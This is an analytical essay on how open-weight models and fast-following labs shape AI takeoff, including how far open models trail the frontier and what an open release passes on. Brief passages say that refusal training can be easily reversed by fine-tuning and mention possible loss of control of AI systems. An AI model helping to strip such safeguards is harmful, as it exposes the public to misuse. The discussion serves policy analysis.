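# How open-weight models and fast-following AI labs affect the shape of AI takeoff

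## Takeoff, leaders, followers and open weights

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Research ability defines the period because a system that can do an AI researcher's job can help build a successor that does the job better, and each round may come sooner than the last. If a company's best system matched an ordinary researcher in January and outperformed the company's whole research staff by December, the takeoff would have taken less than a year. The same progress over fifteen years would also be a takeoff, but people would experience it very differently.

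Other developers stay some months behind the leading AI company by downloading open-weight models, training on the leader's outputs, or working out its methods themselves. These followers could change how many organisations go through takeoff together, how fast it happens, and whether anyone can pause partway through.

A takeoff is not certain. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), progress by 2030 could plateau, continue at its recent rate, or speed up sharply if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. There are signs that they are beginning to do so. In November 2026 OpenAI for the first time sold the public a model that it rates "High" for self-improvement, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI equates that level with giving each of its researchers a very capable assistant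 engineer. The rating is OpenAI's own, and such an assistant is still some way from replacing a researcher.

### Leaders, followers and the ways of catching up

The frontier is the most capable AI models that exist at a given date, and the leader is the developer or country that has them. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a frontier model by most measures. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5.2, with looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, in a restricted release to organisations it has approved (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Some developers keep a model for their own staff, so outsiders can only measure the released frontier, meaning the best models available to outside users.

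Companies use the word "frontier" more loosely. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra "our new frontier model" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which is reasonable. But Amazon (2026) introduced its Ergo model on 1 December as a "frontier open-weights model" when the best closed models had passed its overall score about six months earlier.

A fast follower is a developer that reaches a capability within months of the leader, largely by building on what the leader has shown or released. The clearest current case is Moonshot AI, the Chinese startup behind the Kimi models, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about two months after the Anthropic model it matched on one broad index. Diffusion is the part of a follower's progress that it owes to what the leader has already done, and its size is hard to check because a short delay doesn't reveal it. Moonshot could be close behind because it copies well or because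 it does good research.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers set during training), and anyone with the right hardware can run and modify it. According to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs a server with about eight specialised Nvidia cards.

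Open-weight releases include less than open-source ones. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Such releases are rare among the most capable models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an analysis of sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the recipe for its training data. Everyday usage blurs the difference. Gu Yekai writes in People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that "open source" in AI mostly means open weights. The difference matters for takeoff because people who download an open-weight model get a finished model but little of what they would need to build the next one.

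Whether a lab is a follower is also separate from whether it publishes its weights. Alibaba, a follower, announced in August that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top line of models. Three months later it launched Qwen4-Max as a closed product, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Many people assume that Chinese laboratories distill American models, though several of those laboratories deny it. American developers also distill Chinese models. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) cites the Nemotron models of the American chipmaker Nvidia in its discussion of models trained on the outputs of China's DeepSeek.

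Compute is the chips and electricity that developers use to train, test and run models, and a follower can't download it. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models (also known as Zhipu), has delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beats the earlier GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at under a third of the cost, though cost is only a stand-in for compute and OpenAI chose the test.

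### Who leads and who follows in late 2026

The leaders are three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Their order could easily change. On the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 is first with 65 points at its maximum setting, but one setting lower the top models tie at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Most of the strongest followers are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the leading open-weight model, ahead of those from Z.ai (GLM-5.3), DeepSeek (V4.1 Flash), Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax. Alibaba is comparably capable, though its newest flagship is closed. In the week of July when Moonshot launched the earlier Kimi K3, models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and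 Z.ai held the top five places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Western open-weight developers include Amazon, the French company Mistral, and Meta. On DeepSWE, a coding test in Amazon's launch material, Amazon's Ergo scores 74 against Kimi K3.1 Pro's 78, while Mistral Large 4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open score below 60.

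### Lag and gap

"How far behind?" has two answers, one in time and one in ability. The lag is how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The capability gap is the difference in ability between them on the same date, in points on some scale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives both for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026, using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index:

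- Lag: Kimi's score was one that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.
- Gap: Kimi scored 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, a difference of 31 points.

The two don't convert at a fixed rate. Amazon's Ergo, at 323, was only 14 points below Kimi, but its lag was 177 days, almost twice as long. The rate depends on how fast the leader moved through that stretch of the scale. With steady progress the relation is simple:

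gap = leader's pace × lag

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of open-weight models behind the leader since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. That implies the leader gains about two points a month. If AI began to help with AI research and the leader's pace tripled to six points a month, while followers halved their lag to two months, the gap in ability would grow from 8 points to 12. The claim that "the gap is closing" is therefore ambiguous in arguments about takeoff unless it specifies time or ability.

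Point gaps and time lags both have weaknesses. Point gaps depend on the index and the task. The same two models are 31 points apart on the Progress Index and 18 apart on the Intelligence Index. In Amazon's own runs, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, by 78 to 71, but scores only 36 on a set of scientific tasks, against 68 for GPT-6 Astra. Neither closed model was its maker's newest by then. Lags depend on which release date is used for the open model. Raschka uses the day its weights became public, which for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 4 November and gave a lag of 64 days at release. Moonshot had offered the model as a service since 23 October, and using that date gives 52 days. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

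Catch-up time, a separate quantity, is the number of months a follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. A follower that is four months and 8 points behind, and that gains one point a month on its own, would need eight months. A follower that gained most of its speed from copying may need far longer, because it would run out of things to copy.

### Two meanings of "continuous"

People who expect a gentle takeoff often call it continuous, which can mean two things. Takeoff can be smooth over time, with no sudden jumps at the frontier, or smooth across actors, with nobody far ahead of the rest. Neither implies the other, as the invented numbers below show. In the "solo" world, one company improves by five points every month and its nearest follower by one. In the "pack" world, every company improves slowly until month seven, when a new method adds almost fifty points to all their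 models at once.

| Month | Solo: leader | Solo: follower | Pack: leader | Pack: follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| 3 | 115 | 101 | 101 | 99 |
| 6 | 130 | 104 | 102 | 100 |
| 9 | 145 | 107 | 151 | 149 |
| 12 | 160 | 110 | 152 | 150 |

The solo world is perfectly smooth over time. A regulator who tested the leader's models every month would never get a shock, and yet after a year one company is 50 points ahead of everyone else. The pack world is smooth across actors, with a gap of two points from start to finish, and it contains a jump that nobody saw coming. (It also shows how odd lag can look when the frontier stands still: at month six the pack follower is only two points behind, but the leader was at that level six months before.)

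Smoothness over time gives warning, because each new system resembles the ones before it and people can learn from their failures. Smoothness across actors prevents any one company or state from gaining abilities that the others can't counter. Fast followers directly affect smoothness across actors, but their effect on smoothness over time is less obvious, so having many competing labs doesn't by itself show that takeoff will be gradual.

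### Three claims about followers

The most intuitive claim is that followers narrow the differences between actors. If others match whatever the leader achieves within months, even a leader whose research is advancing very quickly cannot keep its abilities to itself. But two organisations that download the same weights can still be unequal, because the one with a thousand times the compute can run a thousand times as many copies. During a takeoff, the number of artificial researchers at work may matter as much as how good each one is.

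Another claim is that followers take away the leader's freedom to slow down. A developer can use its lead for testing, security, or alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), and a close follower leaves less time for these. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic was holding back its next model for at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. A six-week delay is well within a 93-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it may be longer than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google.

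The last claim is that followers speed up the whole field. Competition could push leaders to invest more and release sooner, and leaders can use the methods that followers publish. But followers could also slow the field down. Axios suggests that cheap open models could make it hard for the American companies to justify their enormous investments in their best models, and less investment would presumably slow progress.

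These claims can be accepted or rejected separately. Imagine a pure copier, a company that always matches the leader's model of three months ago and never does anything the leader hasn't done. It flattens differences between companies, since it is always close behind. It need not change the leader's speed, provided that it doesn't take the leader's customers. It only partly limits the leader's freedom to slow down. If the leader stops for a year, the copier draws level after three months and then has nothing left to copy, so the leader loses its advantage but isn't overtaken. A follower with a strong research programme of its own would overtake the leader, even if its lag had been the same as the copier's when the leader stopped.

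If two leading labs are a few weeks apart and everyone else is years behind, neither dares to slow down, even though capability is about as concentrated as it could be without a monopoly. Each lab's pressure to race comes from the other, so removing every open-weight model from the internet would not relieve it.

AI progress can also speed up while the gap between labs widens. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips as a follower, and the follower invents and publishes a training method that halves the compute needed for a given capability. Every lab speeds up, but the leader pulls further ahead if extra compute brings increasing returns once AI systems are doing the research.

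## How far followers trail the leading models

How much any of these claims matters depends on how far the followers trail. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, but other measurements of the best open-weight models of 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Most of that spread comes from the choice of tests and small decisions about how to count the lag, and only a little from differences between the models.

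### Computing a lag

The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the follower's score on a test or index.
2. Find the earliest date on which a leading model scored at least as high.
3. Subtract that date from the follower's release date (or from today's date, to see how far behind it is now).

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI gives it 151.6 on the ECI, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, which puts Kimi 153 days, or about five months, behind.

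Step 2 requires an estimate because no closed model scored exactly 151.6. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the frontier rises in steps. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching a follower to the nearest frontier model above or below it will understate or overstate the lag. Matching Kimi K2.6 to Gemini 3 Pro gives 153 days, which is probably too short because Gemini 3 Pro was already better. Matching it to GPT-5 gives 256 days, which is too long. A straight line between the two closed models' scores reaches 151.6 in late September 2025, for a lag of about 208 days. scaling01 favours a version of this last approach that fits smooth lines to all the data.

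The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the 157.7 scored by GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model on sale at the time. The errors in the two scores are partly shared, so this overlap doesn't mean the models are equal. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results many times, recalculates every model's score each time, and treats the open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. This threshold is generous to open models. If Kimi met it against GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2, but not against the models that overtook GPT-5.2 Pro on 5 February 2026, its lag would be only 74 days.

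| Rule for matching Kimi K2.6 | Point on the closed frontier | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest frontier model below | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 256 days |
| Straight line between the models on either side | Late September 2025 | 208 days |
| First frontier model above | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
| Near misses count as ties (hypothetical) | End of GPT-5.2 Pro's lead, 5 February 2026 | 74 days |

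Every row uses the same model and index, yet the longest lag is more than three times the shortest. A difference between two published lags may therefore reflect different measurement rules rather than a change in how far followers trail.

### Short lags and large gaps

When Kimi K2.6 came out, it was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to almost 8 points, while the lag went from 153 days to 156. The lag depends on when the leader passed the follower's current level, so the leader's later progress doesn't affect it.

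*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that on 17 June 2026 the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with 51 points. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, a short lag by historical standards. But Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released about a week before 17 June, scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was also nine points behind the newer model.

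The 3.4-month lag is also how long the open developers took to close the last gap, and they had only just begun to close the new one. Using it to estimate when they will have a model as good as Fable 5 means assuming that the next catch-up will take about as long as the last.

### Epoch's series

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 points since January 2023. The gap varied widely over that period. It took about 14 months for an open model, DeepSeek-V2, to catch up with GPT-4. In the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

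The second measurement covers 1 January to 28 May 2026 and puts the gap at four months and 8 points, which Epoch AI calls slightly larger than before. The extra month is weak evidence of growth, because it is well within the error of the earlier estimate and because the method changed. The October figure measures how long open models took to reach each level of the scale. The May figure averages the lag over every day, including days when the newest open model was ageing and had no successor yet.

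The tie rule matters more than the extra month. When Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher than the closed one, the average lag went from four months to six. A separate series suggests that six is the better number. The closed frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, or about 1.2 a month. At that pace, 8 points are nearly seven months of progress. (Dividing 8 points by four months gives a pace of two points a month, which is too fast, because the four months already include a generous allowance for ties.)

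Epoch AI also reports that American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Chinese models were further behind than open models, even though the best open models are now Chinese, because the best open models in the first part of that period were American, above all Meta's Llama family. Now that Chinese companies lead the open-weight field, the Chinese lag can't be longer than the open-weight lag if both are measured the same way. It can be shorter, since some of the best Chinese models are closed.

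### Series from other measurers

Raschka's figures come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed to compare models released years apart on one consistent scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Raschka also gives the lag at release for earlier open-weight flagships.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind at release |
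|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

It's hard to see a trend in these lags. The Kimi release of November 2026 has the shortest, but the lag for a Llama model released more than two years earlier is at most a week longer. The figures also cover only selected flagship models and measure each lag at release, when it is smallest. After that, the lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model.

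In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of one continuous series. They argue that every benchmark belongs to its own period, because its makers design it to separate the models of the day and lose interest when everyone scores well. They divide language model history into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agentic (models that carry out long tasks with tools). For each era they picked a set of tests, ran most of them themselves, set the era's best result to 100 and averaged the scores.

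Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. In the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models didn't close that gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, nearly seventeen months after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek-R1 began 12.1 points behind, and an updated R1 closed the gap 8.5 months after OpenAI released o1-preview. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

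That is a striking pattern, but it rests on three data points, and the last depends on which model opened the agentic era. GPT-5.2 outscored Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Using GPT-5.2 instead, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, which is less than a halving. The design also measures how long one breakthrough stays exclusive, not how far followers are from the frontier. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

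DeepSeek-R1 is a good check on these estimates because two of the series cover it. Raschka finds that R1 matched o1-preview on the day R1 was released, 130 days after o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues find that it was 12.1 points short that day, and the updated version came out four months later. The two accounts differ because they use different tests on the same model.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index compares models using Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best American model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, by 1,503 to 1,464, or 2.7%. The Next Web compares this with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those older figures come from a range of benchmarks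 and aren't directly comparable to a percentage of an Arena rating. Over a partly overlapping period, the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%.

The two trends are compatible because China narrowed its gap with the United States partly through closed models. If the best Chinese model is 2.7% behind the leader and the best open model is 3.3% behind the same leader, then the best Chinese model isn't open.

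Percentages make these gaps hard to picture, because the zero on a rating scale of this kind is arbitrary. Arena's ratings work much like chess ratings, where a lead of d points gives an expected share of wins of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 39 points means people would pick the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. In March 2026, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one was roughly 48 points, so people would have picked the closed model about 57% of the time. This small difference in what people like to read may be weak evidence of which model can do a week of research unattended.

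### How far to trust the tests

How Kimi K3 compares with the leading models depends heavily on the test. It scored above Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. In an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, Kimi K3 came third on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public coding test, and tenth on the Vals Index v2, which is closer to practical work.

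A likely reason is that developers can practise for public tests. The questions may leak into the training data, or developers may build training exercises that closely resemble the test. In spring 2026 open models trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months across eight private benchmarks, whose questions their owners keep secret, and by roughly 4 to 6 months across nine public ones, so the public tests understated the lag by almost a factor of two.

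Those numbers come from setting thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and measuring the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For instance, o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months. There were about 110 such crossings. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own four-month figure and suggests that open developers may tune more aggressively to public benchmarks.

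The factor of two is probably somewhat too large, for several reasons:

- People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to a Chinese company's servers, so they often use other firms that host the open models. Bugs in the hosting can quietly make a model worse. Cloutier and colleagues tried to avoid this by reproducing the software, hardware and settings in use when each open model came out.
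- Some "private" tests are less private for American companies. OpenAI has had access to parts of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and closed models may have had some exposure to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Either would make closed models look better than they are.
- The first model across a threshold has often had a lucky run. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so the closed side gets more chances to be lucky.
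- Most benchmarks haven't tested every important model, and somebody has to judge whether a missing one would have crossed a threshold sooner. Here the first judge was an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, and its human supervisors overruled it in several cases.

Followers could trail by more on everyday tasks than on private tests, though nobody has measured this directly. Developers and benchmark makers both choose tasks with answers a computer can check, so even a private test may resemble what the models practised on. Large closed developers also have more business customers and more feedback from real use.

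Lambert (2026), who helps build open models, writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that his team decided to stop averaging its own test results because an average can hide one result that is dramatically worse than the rest. He expects open models to stay close to the leading models in coding, where public code is plentiful and a computer can check the answer. If so, a composite score that includes a lot of coding would make open models look closer to the leading models than they are overall.

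Saturated tests also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 scored 96.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 96.7%. The leaders have almost no room left to improve, so any follower that keeps improving will close the gap on this test, even if it isn't catching up elsewhere. Test makers respond by replacing the questions, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. On 30 April 2026 the best open models scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By 17 June the best open model scored 51, because the scale had changed and not because open models had got worse.

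Finally, all these series measure only the released frontier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it.

Because of these problems, three or four months seems too short an estimate of the lag in general ability. Six to eight months seems fairer for 2026. Epoch AI's stricter rule gives six, and Lambert expects open models to keep trailing by six to nine. Epoch AI found that the lag in September was about seven months on reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture, a task few developers are likely to have trained for. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity.

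### Has the lag shrunk since 2023?

The gap between open models and the leading models has shrunk since 2023, and most of the change came early. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but by the time of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 they were matching newer models within a few months. It is much less clear how the gap has changed since January 2025.

The argument that the lag continues to shrink relies on the Intelligence Index. Using that index, yaroslavvb finds that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. But these lags come from applying June 2026 tests to 2024 models, which score so low on them that their order is unreliable. On tests from its own time, DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, which was then about seven months old, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 in a comparison by Cloutier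 and colleagues. This suggests that the lag peaked lower, and so has fallen more slowly, than the index shows.

In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the same index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but he didn't believe this projection. When he repeated the analysis on each of the 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis publishes and averaged the results, the lag stayed almost flat at just under five months for the whole period, and much of the models' overall improvement was in coding. On 3 December, the day of Raschka's reading, the best open model was 93 days behind.

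By contrast, on the 17 public and private benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, which is weak evidence of the same trend. Lambert thought in February 2026 that the gap was holding steady at about six months, which fits the mixed evidence since January 2025 better than a clear fall or rise would.

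## What an open-weight release passes on, and how soon

If open models trail by six to eight months, people will probably be able to download, within a year, most of what the leaders sell today. A rival that works out a leader's methods gains the capability only for itself, while an open-weight release gives it to anyone with suitable hardware, including people who do no AI research. How much they gain depends on what the download contains and on what they already own.

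### What the download contains

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machines for the cost of the computing, without anyone else seeing their questions. The developer can't alter or retire their copy. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples to make it better at a particular job. This costs far less than the original training because the weights already hold the results of that training. They can also study the model's internal workings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that some of its own safety research needs access to weights.

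Other developers can use the weights as a base for their own post-training, the final stage of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, reason and use tools. *Open models recap* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) says that companies training models for specialised tasks have mostly started from Alibaba's Qwen models and Z.ai's GLM models. Post-training can add a lot. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and wrote in its announcement that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). An outside developer starting from the published GLM-5.2 would lack Z.ai's data and training exercises. Even so, a model's scores on release day are a poor guide to the best performance that people will eventually get from it.

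Fine-tuning also changes what a model refuses to do, sometimes by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training, and adds that standard tests often miss the change.

Most releases leave out the training data and code, so nobody else can repeat the training run or test the effect of changing an early decision. Users also have to supply their own compute, which matters more for larger models.

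### Kimi K3

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. It released a technical report and some of its infrastructure technology at the same time, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

In Moonshot AI's own comparison, K3 came close to the best closed models then on sale. The model's documentation, *Kimi K3*, gives it 67.5 on the coding test DeepSWE, against 70 for Claude Fable 5 and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. PostTrainBench matters more for takeoff because it tests how well a model can post-train another model. K3 scored 36.6 on it, between GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.6 and Fable 5 at 41.4. Moonshot ran all three models itself, on weaker chips than the official test uses, so differences of a few points may mean little. But anyone who could run K3 at the end of July probably had an assistant for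 AI research not far below the best on sale.

Few people could run K3 themselves. It is as large as its successor, K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, most of which Moonshot divided into blocks called experts, 896 to a layer. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model uses only 16 experts per layer. That limits the computation to about 104 billion parameters, or 4% of the total. The next token may need different experts, though, so all 1.56 terabytes of the model have to stay in memory. Developers often shrink a model by storing its numbers less precisely, but Moonshot had already trained K3 to work with four-bit weights, which leaves less room to shrink it further.

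K3, like K3.1 Pro, needs a data-centre server. Brand says that just loading its weights takes a full server of Nvidia's B300 chips, and he expected fine-tuning it to be "super hard" for the same reason.

Most people who wanted K3 therefore had to rent it, and the licence gave Moonshot a say in who could rent it out. Any company that sells access to models, with group revenue above $20 million over twelve months, has to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter when the weights came out. Hosts of an open model can normally undercut its maker, but at least on the first day, most of these charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

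Brand had used K3 heavily through Moonshot's service before the weights were public. He found its code simpler and easier to read than that of OpenAI's coding models, but it missed unusual cases that those models caught. He put it at about the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for his work. It was also slow because Moonshot's servers were overloaded. Lambert thought a model of this size might need an extra month before people could fine-tune it and use it at scale, which would make its real lag longer than its release date suggests. Brand was more optimistic about running it, since hosting companies now often get the weights early and have their software ready by release day.

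### Why the floor doesn't fall

A developer that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. It loses this control after an open release, and as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, nobody can recall the weights. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, stays in the weights, but users can often reverse it easily. Licences are also a weak safeguard. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese developers used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibited.

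Researchers are looking for safeguards that would still work after a model's weights are released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its priorities methods that make a model reliably "unlearn" dangerous abilities, and tools for tracing harmful models in circulation, on the grounds that prevention alone won't be enough.

Every open release therefore sets a minimum level of capability that anyone with the hardware can have from then on, whatever the leaders decide. At any date,

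capability floor = the best open-weight model released so far

The floor set by open-weight models can rise but can't fall. If every laboratory stopped work tomorrow, it would remain at least at the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro and rise slowly as people found better ways to use and fine-tune existing models. The floor also depends on the least cautious developer with a strong model, since, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

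The floor depends on the hardware an actor has. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. Developers achieve this by improving small models rather than shrinking the largest ones, since a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory holds only about a fiftieth of K3. A new capability appears at a few leading labs, reaches anyone who can pay for a data-centre server some months later, and reaches the owner of a good gaming computer within about a year. The last step may take longer for work that runs unattended for hours, which general test scores don't capture well.

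While a model needs a server the size of K3's, most users will go through a hosting company, which can notice suspicious customers and refuse to serve them, but nobody can do that once users can run the model at home.

### The lag as warning time

The lag between the leaders and everyone else gives society some notice before a capability spreads. In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, built a strategy on this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agreed that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier, that plenty of people would attempt them, and that society isn't ready, but she rejected the conclusion that governments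 must block access indefinitely.

Toner's main reason is that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Policies aimed at the frontier can therefore work, because only a few actors can afford the computing clusters. A policy aimed at a fixed ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people and smaller machines every year. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

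She proposes using the months between when the leaders gain an ability and when everyone has it as an "adaptation buffer" for building defences. For cybersecurity, that could mean helping power and water operators rework their security, or building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software before attackers have them. For biology, it could mean screening orders of synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these only as sketches, since she isn't an expert in either field.

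The buffer can be longer or shorter than the lag because it starts when people can clearly see an ability coming. That may be before any model has the ability, or after one does if the leader keeps its results private. Toner thought the buffer for help with making known pathogens had already begun in 2025, because OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. Toner would lengthen the buffer with better forecasts and modest delays before capable models become open.

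Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so society should also reduce the harm that a given amount of spread would do.

The argument depends on defenders preparing faster than capability spreads, and Toner doesn't claim that they always can. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption and possible loss of control of AI systems, which is roughly what a fast takeoff would look like. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. Societies have experience adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but not to machines more capable than themselves.

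### How long the warning lasts in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the best field for testing the idea, because the abilities are already dangerous and several organisations have measured the lag. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst might manage to work that needs a decade of experience. It also tested them on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a model has to carry out a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

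| Measurement | Open model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Closed frontier | 6–10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
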